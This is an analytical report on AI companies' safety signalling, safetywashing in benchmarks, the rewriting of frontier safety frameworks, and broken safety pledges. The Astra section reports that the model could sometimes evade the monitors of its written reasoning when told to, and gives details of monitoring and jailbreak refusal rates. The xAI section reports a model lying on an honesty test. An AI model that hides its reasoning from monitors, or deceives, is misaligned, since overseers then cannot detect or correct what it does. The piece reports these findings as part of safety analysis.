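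Expense alone doesn't make an act informative. If a laboratory costs each of two companies $90 million and the reward for each is $100 million, both will build it, so the public can't tell from the laboratory which company is safer.

In practice, most signals only change the probability that a company is careful, because some careless companies send them too. Suppose an outsider gives a company a 50% chance of being careful. If 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones would take some action, seeing the company take it raises that chance to 75%. If 80% of careless companies would take it, the chance rises only to 53%.

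*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises similar questions about how easily a company can fake a signal, and how context and perverse incentives affect what the signal means.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology applied this thinking to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. They define a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender's political standing, reputation or finances if the sender fails to follow through. They describe four kinds, and the last column of the table shows the result of the separation test for each.

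| Kind | When the sender pays | Example in *Decoding Intentions* | How a careless company could still send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test models | By rewriting the promise, or if nobody checks |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | By using the facilities to improve its products |
| Installment costs | In the future, as the commitment continues | Sustained verification of AI systems | By stopping once attention fades |
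| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models | If the research pays off without making anything safer |

The concepts of installment and reducible costs come from Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a study of international relations. Quek starts from the problem that war and other bad outcomes can follow when nobody can send a credible signal. In principle, even a modest reducible cost can persuade if the investment is worthwhile only for a sender who follows through.

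Tying hands is the kind of signal AI companies use most, because every pledge and safety framework is an attempt at it. It works only if the promise is hard to back out of. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the company's rewritten safety framework, concludes that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". If that is right, the new framework describes what Anthropic plans to do but does little to deter the company from changing its mind.

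### The comparison that angered OpenAI

A case study in "Decoding Intentions" compares how OpenAI and Anthropic released their language models. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated the GPT-4 system card as a real signal of care, since OpenAI spent time and money on the tests and risked its reputation by publishing the model's faults. But they thought that the launch of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed the card and appeared to spur frantic corner-cutting elsewhere. Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. "Decoding Intentions" classes the business Anthropic gave up by waiting as an installment cost.

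Toner was a member of OpenAI's board. Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising a competitor's. The board dismissed him in November 2023, weeks after the paper came out. It said that he had not been consistently candid with it, and did not cite the paper. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. His complaint suggests that he thought the comparison could damage OpenAI's reputation, even in a policy paper that few customers would read.

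NDTV reports that Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, and kept it back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race". He added that Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of that choice, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

This delay is one of the better examples of restraint in the industry, but its strength as a signal depends on what Anthropic expected to lose in 2022, when nobody knew how popular chatbots would become. The eventual loss was probably much larger than the one it had knowingly accepted. The delay was also nearly invisible to the public at the time, which makes it hard to dismiss as marketing. But an act nobody sees can't signal anything until the company talks about it later, when it gives up little by doing so.

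### Interpretability, bad test results and delay as signals

Interpretability research is expensive, but good papers bring prestige and attract researchers, who can also work on commercial models. A careless company with enough money would get the same benefits, so having an interpretability team is weak evidence that a company is careful about safety. A company reveals more when it uses interpretability tools on a model it is about to sell and publishes what it finds, because it can't know beforehand that the results will be flattering. Prestige is also a less likely motive when a company publishes evidence against its own methods, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders.

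Publishing bad red-team results is more like the compensation offer in the table, because a company with more to hide loses more by doing it. If customers treat silence as bad news, the company with the fewest faults publishes first, the next-best company publishes to avoid being grouped with the worst, and eventually only the worst stay silent. But this works only when outsiders know that the silent companies have results to publish. Otherwise a company can skip the test and have nothing to report.

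Readers can also punish the wrong company. A company that looks for ten kinds of fault and reports three may get worse headlines than one that looks for none. Readers need to know how thoroughly a company searched before they can learn much from the number of faults it reports.

Delaying a release loses revenue but can also build demand. If waiting costs a company $60 million in sales and the publicity later brings in $50 million, the net cost is $10 million, and a careless company could get the same publicity. According to a report on the limited release of Claude Mythos carried by TPI Media Group, awe of Anthropic's technology boosts its business and would make it more attractive to investors if it sold shares. A delay is more convincing as a sign of caution when a competitor is about to launch something similar, because the lost customers may never come back.

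### Customers, staff, investors and legislators

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, dated 26 October, is the clearest evidence that a company addresses safety claims to investors. It presents Anthropic's corporate structure as part of the company's commitment to safe and responsible AI. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board.

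This structure constrains the company, because ordinary shareholders can't simply vote in directors who will put profit first. It constrains the founders much less. They hold 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, and Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

The filing also lists among its business risks that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Such a warning is weak evidence of care, because companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from investors. More relevant to signalling is a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", which Stanciuc (2026) quotes in *Anthropic IPO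 filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. This suggests that a reputation for safety can harm a company as well as earn it money.

Investors would like to hear that safety costs little, but legislators should be impressed only if it costs a lot. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices. The company would probably stress both to a different audience, and Amodei did so that month in a public exchange with a critic.

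Staff are harder to fool, since they see much of what happens inside the company. Anthropic recruited many people who feared that AI could end humanity. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tension among effective altruists, true believers and those looking forward to the share sale, as well as a bitter split from the safety movement that helped create the company. Believing in the mission can also make staff less critical. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the US government.

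A reputation for safety can give a company influence over the laws legislators write. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. Anthropic also drafted a federal bill, later leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic's record may make legislators more willing to listen to it, but they still need to judge the bill by its text.

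The evidence on business customers is thin. Amodei hoped that interpretability would win customers who need explanations, but that hope isn't evidence of an effect on sales. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that safety talk can backfire, because airlines found that mentioning people's fears about them was worse than saying nothing. AI customers may react differently. Sales figures can't settle the question, since customers may buy Claude simply because they think it is the better model. A more direct test would be to show similar buyers the same product with and without information about its safety work, then compare what they would pay.

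### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work as safety progress when it adds little or no safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for one way this can happen, in which a company reports a higher score on a "safety" benchmark as a safety achievement when the score rose because its model became more capable in general. In the signalling model, a careless company can get such a score without extra effort, because it was going to build the more capable model anyway.

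They first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If B is the table of standardised results and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is:

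capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Finally, they compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark, counting higher scores as safer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
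|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
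| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The average correlation between two benchmarks of general ability was about 0.68. Around half of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. Some were negatively correlated with it, because more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help make weapons.

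Whether a model's calibration appears to improve can depend on the metric. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, also rewards accuracy, and lower scores are better. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it is always 70% confident, and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if it is always 90% confident. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

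Ren and colleagues attribute safetywashing partly to public relations and partly to habits among researchers. People tend to count a well-known safety team's work as safety work whatever it contains, and grant applicants have reason to describe ordinary research as safety research. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a bias benchmark as a safety metric. The benchmark had a 0.77 correlation with capability, and its creators had meant it only as a comparison.

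Readers raised two good objections when the team summarised its work in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The first was that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so a high correlation could partly reflect that work, and that a researcher could lower the correlation by choosing different models. The team agreed that correlations depend on which models are chosen and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point. The second was that correlation ignores the size of the effect. If a score barely moves as models improve, nobody can advertise the change as a great advance, even if the rankings match perfectly.

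An improvement can still be worthwhile when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever caused the change. It is misleading, though, to credit safety work for the improvement, or to treat it as evidence that overall risk has fallen when knowledge useful for weapons has also grown.

Later work supports the warning about choosing models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Across seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The benchmarks also ranked models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, was the safest of the 18 at refusing to complete harmful tasks, but it correctly cleared only 4% of harmless records in a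 test of judging other agents' conduct. Such a model could appear to be the safest or among the worst, depending on which benchmark a company chose.

In that second test, a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the headline measure, higher than five of the 21 real models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks cited by Wang and colleagues, found recurring gaps between the behaviour the benchmarks measure and the claims about risk based on them.

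Resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability in the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, so a company that improves it has probably done some work aimed at it. Red-teaming is therefore not necessarily a form of safetywashing. The study did not test interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's main defence of building frontier models is what Amodei calls the "race to the top". The strongest version of the argument is that companies avoid a safety practice because they think it will hurt their business too much, and that one company can remove this excuse by adopting the practice and still selling a leading model. Customers, staff and legislators then ask the others why they haven't followed, and a practice that several companies already use is easier to write into law. A company with a mediocre model can't have this effect, because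 its rivals can blame the safety practice for the model's quality. Amodei therefore holds that the strategy works far better for a company at the frontier.

Amodei repeated the argument in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed to contradict its image. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and dropping a commitment to slow down or stop alone. Amodei called the spending ordinary business, defended the change to the framework as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. He also listed safety measures from the past year. He said these had been commercially costly and far outweighed Calvin's list.

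Some of these measures pass the separation test better than others. Refusing to sell to companies based in China gives up revenue, and strict biological safeguards turn away some legitimate users. Supporting chip export controls is a less clear case, since they also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly but thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them. The list as a whole is more persuasive than any one item, because a sceptic needs a separate selfish explanation for each. However, Amodei gave no total for either list, so his claim that one far outweighs the other is hard to check.

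A better test of the strategy is whether competitors copied Anthropic's practices. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, shortly before sixteen companies promised frameworks in Seoul. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company, and OpenAI announced similar agreements about a month later. The timing is consistent with copying, but governments were also pressing for frameworks in 2023, and the White House Accord had called for outside evaluators just before the 2026 announcements. OpenAI had also staged the release of GPT-2 two years before Anthropic existed, when Amodei and Clark still worked at OpenAI, so not every practice started at Anthropic.

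Practices that require larger sacrifices have spread less. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continued to back them. Anthropic retreated from its promise to stop even if other companies did not. Mowshowitz also interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators by itself, but will adopt its other "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry does. That position is sensible for a company that fears losing its lead, but the race to the top was supposed to overcome this reluctance to act alone.

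On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed a public statement against Anthropic's safety branding. The signatories object that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre and co-wrote the safetywashing study, has also advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, but the objection doesn't depend on who makes it. If Anthropic's strategy requires staying at the frontier, that strategy can justify developing AI at almost any speed. After the Accord, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the remarks Amodei later agreed the company could have handled better.

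The evidence therefore best supports a modest version of the argument, that a leading company can help spread practices its competitors can adopt without great sacrifice. To support the stronger version, Anthropic would need to show that its example led competitors to make sacrifices they would otherwise have refused, and that this reduced risk by more than its own models and spending increased it.

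## Safety frameworks: promises with conditions, and how they were rewritten

An AI company's safety framework contains the promises that could hurt its business most if it had to keep them, such as stopping training or holding back a finished model. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three began with the same kind of promise, that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. All three companies have since rewritten the conditions.

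### From a capability to a decision

Each framework identifies a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it, describes how to test for it, lists the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs, and names the people who decide. For example, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, puts a model at the threshold for cyberattacks when it can solve, half of the time, hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The company has to secure the weights against theft by most attackers before developing such a model, and verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities before releasing it.

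The companies' own rules leave more to judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, and this is how it applies to hacking:

| Step | OpenAI's rule | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cybersecurity is one of three tracked areas, with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement | Which dangers are plausible and severe enough to track |
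| Threshold | A Critical model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | How many systems are "many", and what counts as hardened |
| Test | Automated tests with preset warning scores, then closer study by experts if needed | Whether the scores reflect what the model could really do |
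| Safeguard | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Decision | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them | Whether to accept advice that would delay a product |

OpenAI itself makes every judgement in the last column. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

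More exact wording would help, but companies would still have to use judgement, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. When it rewrote its policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty.

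The other two frameworks differ from OpenAI's mainly in the details. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and uses early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches one. Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to sets of required safeguards called AI Safety Levels. For future models, it now prefers to ask what a developer would have to argue, and to whom, to show that the risk is contained. Anthropic's chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own assessment is good enough.

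### How the promises to stop changed

Anthropic's first policy required it to pause training if its progress outran "our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" (quoted in PC Gamer). *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The table shows how the three companies' rules on stopping have changed since then.

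| Date | Company | Rule on stopping or withholding a model | Company's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training of more powerful models if safety work falls behind | (First version) |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if that risk is "high" or lower | (First version) |
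| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Put release or development on hold, or take extra precautions, if a model triggers a warning before its safeguards are ready | (First version) |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Still no training or release without adequate safeguards, but a broader argument about the model's abilities replaces preset tests | Preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Use of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Some measures do society little good unless every developer uses them |
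| April 2025 | OpenAI | No release of a High model without sufficient safeguards; for a Critical model, "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards; OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | More dangerous models were close, and a careless rival would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay promised only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors | A company that stops alone may leave less careful developers to set the pace |

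OpenAI's 2025 version was stricter than its first in at least one respect. The 2023 limits applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas a Critical capability now triggers a halt by itself. But the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards it considers good enough.

The clause on rivals is a clearer loosening. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival did and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The announcement is valuable because outsiders would at least know about the change, but staying more protective than the rival is a weak limit. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attacks and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could meet that condition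 with safeguards that stopped 61%.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by dividing its policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), promises a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If competitors are close and all of them can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

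Neither promise covers a race with one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It did add a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also added a requirement that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, both approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies largely by pointing to the risks competitors already create.

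Even a small change to a threshold can affect these promises. A model can count as able to automate AI research if AI doubles the rate of progress. In the policy's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). But if progress from other sources slowed, a year without AI tools might bring only a threefold gain, which AI tools could raise back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate (3 × 3 = 9), but overall progress would be no faster than before. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that this case does not cross the threshold.

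It explained that the threshold should apply to AI progress that feeds on itself and accelerates, and that in this case progress would only continue at its old pace. That definition is reasonable, but it means AI could do half the work of advancing the field without triggering either promise to delay.

### Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's rule for Critical models was first tested in August 2026, with its model Astra. Under the 2025 framework, if a model was rated Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Those safeguards had to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, even if OpenAI never released the model. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level.

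Events moved quickly:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.
- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in part of its training and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold.
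- On 28 August it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI does not appear to have changed the framework before it rated Astra. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI had expected to have the new rules ready in time and did not, but it didn't loosen the definition to release Astra.

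It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because it stopped some of the work and continued the rest under new controls. It also attributes the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, rather than to the Critical rating. In OpenAI's favour, the halt was only supposed to last until stricter security requirements existed, and it had set such requirements by the time it concluded that Astra was Critical. One could still object that OpenAI was working out the requirements while it continued to develop the model they were meant to cover.

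OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitors raise a top-priority alert that they can't dismiss within 30 minutes. The delay was short, and the release came only 27 days after the first warning.

The rating required judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and built a working attack. That copy of the browser turned out to lack some protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

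Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. OpenAI could have cited these failures to argue for the less demanding High rating. It deserves credit for choosing the stricter "Critical" rating, even if that also advertises how powerful the model is.

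OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to check. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But one of the safeguards is monitoring Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals there and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. OpenAI's leaders weighed all this in an internal report. The public has only a summary of that report, and the framework gives no figure for checking their judgement.

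Irregular and the red-teaming companies worked from outside, but OpenAI reports their results in its own system card. A reader who has only the card therefore has evidence for both the rating and the safeguards at the second level of checking, documented by the company.

### Learning from experience, or moving the goalposts?

Anthropic defends its rewrite by arguing that the old policy required one company to do things that only governments or the whole industry could achieve. It cites RAND, a policy research organisation, which found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it argues that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose and that admitting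 the problem was better.

That is a good argument against keeping a promise in name only. Some of the earlier changes also look more like ordinary learning than an escape from a limit. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months (Anthropic, 2026). It then lengthened the interval to six months because the old schedule had encouraged rushed work.

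Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near a danger threshold, and described this as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and raises the question, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

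The timing supports the critics. In May 2025, the month one of its security standards first applied to its models, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold. Anthropic argues that sophisticated insiders mattered little to the dangers in question, and in February 2026 it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its model. But both changes came when a rule was about to require something of the company or had just begun to.

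Anthropic's reasons also have more to do with politics than with safety research. Competitors were already racing when it first promised to pause, in September 2023. It later learned that governments had moved slowly and that the other companies might not stop with it. This may well be a sound reason not to stop alone, since a pause by one careful company could leave AI development to careless ones. But a promise to pause is only needed when there is pressure to continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because that pressure was likely to be too strong.

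In August 2026 both companies acted in line with their safety frameworks. Anthropic said that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI, which still had its halt rule, disclosed that it had paused some work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. The halt rule was probably not the only reason for the pause, which also followed the Hugging Face break-in. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused.

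### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. Between September 2023 and July 2026 Anthropic issued nine versions, five of them in less than five months of 2026.

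A promise that a company can change still has some value. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and logs each change, so anyone can see what it gave up and criticise it. But such a promise restrains a company only while the embarrassment of changing it would hurt the company more than keeping it would. A pause costs more as a company's revenue grows, so a small laboratory's promise may not hold once the laboratory is a large business. A company may also break its promise without changing the text. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of doing this with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

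The promise would be firmer if a company had to announce any loosening of its framework 90 days before using it. Under that rule, OpenAI could not have relaxed its framework for Astra, because only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. Stricter rules could still take effect at once. But people may disagree about which changes are stricter, as Anthropic's July revision of its research threshold shows, and the company shouldn't settle that itself.

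Requiring outside consent for changes would restrain companies more. Anthropic could begin by giving the trust a veto over changes to the policy, on which it now has only a right to be consulted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust a similar power over the choice of external reviewers. The trust is part of Anthropic's own structure, however, so consent from a fully independent evaluator or a regulator would be more convincing. But a company might then be stuck with a bad rule while it waits for permission to correct it.

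Both companies have separate documents for what the law requires, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May. About once a year, Anthropic commissions outside reviewers to check whether it followed the main procedures in its voluntary policy. The reviewers would have no grounds to object if the board followed the correct process to approve a weaker policy.

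## Promises compared with conduct, case by case

To show that a company broke a safety promise, outsiders need the promise's exact wording and good evidence of what the company did, but they have often had only one of the two.

### Promises from before 2025

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. Late that year, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early version of GPT-4, but the board had not reviewed the test. The public learned of the breach about a year and a half later, in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, then confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's review.

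In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new group, the Superalignment team, "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then cited about six people who said that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that the team never got close to its 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" on safety, but gave no figure for the team's computing power.

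The team almost certainly never received the full amount, since the promise covered four years and the team lasted ten months. The evidence that OpenAI was falling short before the team ended comes mostly from anonymous sources, and the promise set no yearly amounts to measure against. OpenAI could still argue that it has until July 2027 to use that much computing power on the problem through other teams. A fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 would be a small part of what it has now.

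Britain's early access to new models is harder to judge. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading companies had agreed to work with governments on testing models before release. Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute (now AISI) anything close to early access. OpenAI and Meta had not, and Anthropic had released Claude 3 without doing so. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The companies had not done what the government announced, but the agreement was too loose to show which of them had broken it. Access later improved: Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026. However, Anthropic again gave the institute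 no early access when it released Mythos 5.1.

OpenAI had also promised in 2023 to red-team its major models. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a Washington Post article reporting that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in one week in 2024. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe, and that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. The short timetable is well supported, but it did not break the promise, because the 2023 commitments set no minimum time for testing.

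### xAI's late framework and its honesty limit

Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. By then it had published only a draft, which Brittney Gallagher describes as largely placeholders in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In the draft, xAI promised a revised version within three months, but it published this only in August, about three months after its own deadline and six months after the Seoul one. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, noticed the missed deadline. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay. Anyone can confirm the breach because the promise and the publication were both public.

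The August version of xAI's safety policy set an unusually exact limit by ruling out the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly state falsehoods under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported that the watchdog AI Lab Watch found the conflict in xAI's own documents. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts by itself, as coding models often do.

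xAI published both the limit and the score, so only an exemption for coding models could excuse the release, and xAI should have written that into the framework beforehand. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. That could mean xAI made the model more honest or trained it to do better on this one test. At the end of the year, xAI (2025) issued another version of its framework, written to comply with California's new AI law.

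### Missing safety documents in 2025, and later practice

The White House commitments of 2023 called for a public report with every significant new model in scope. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card, the company's name for a system card, on 16 April, 22 days later. When reporters noticed that the card was missing, Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety. Once the card came out, outside experts complained that it contained little detail. Calling the release experimental is a weak excuse for the delay, because members of the public were already using the model.

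OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. When reporters asked, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. Two days later it released the stronger o3 and o4-mini with a system card, and in May it added safety results for GPT-4.1 to a public web page. OpenAI published less than usual for GPT-4.1, but probably did not break the 2023 pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the existing ones.

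xAI went further that July, when it released Grok 4 with no system card. It had tested the model internally but gave no details, as Nolan (2025) reported, and it published a card in August.

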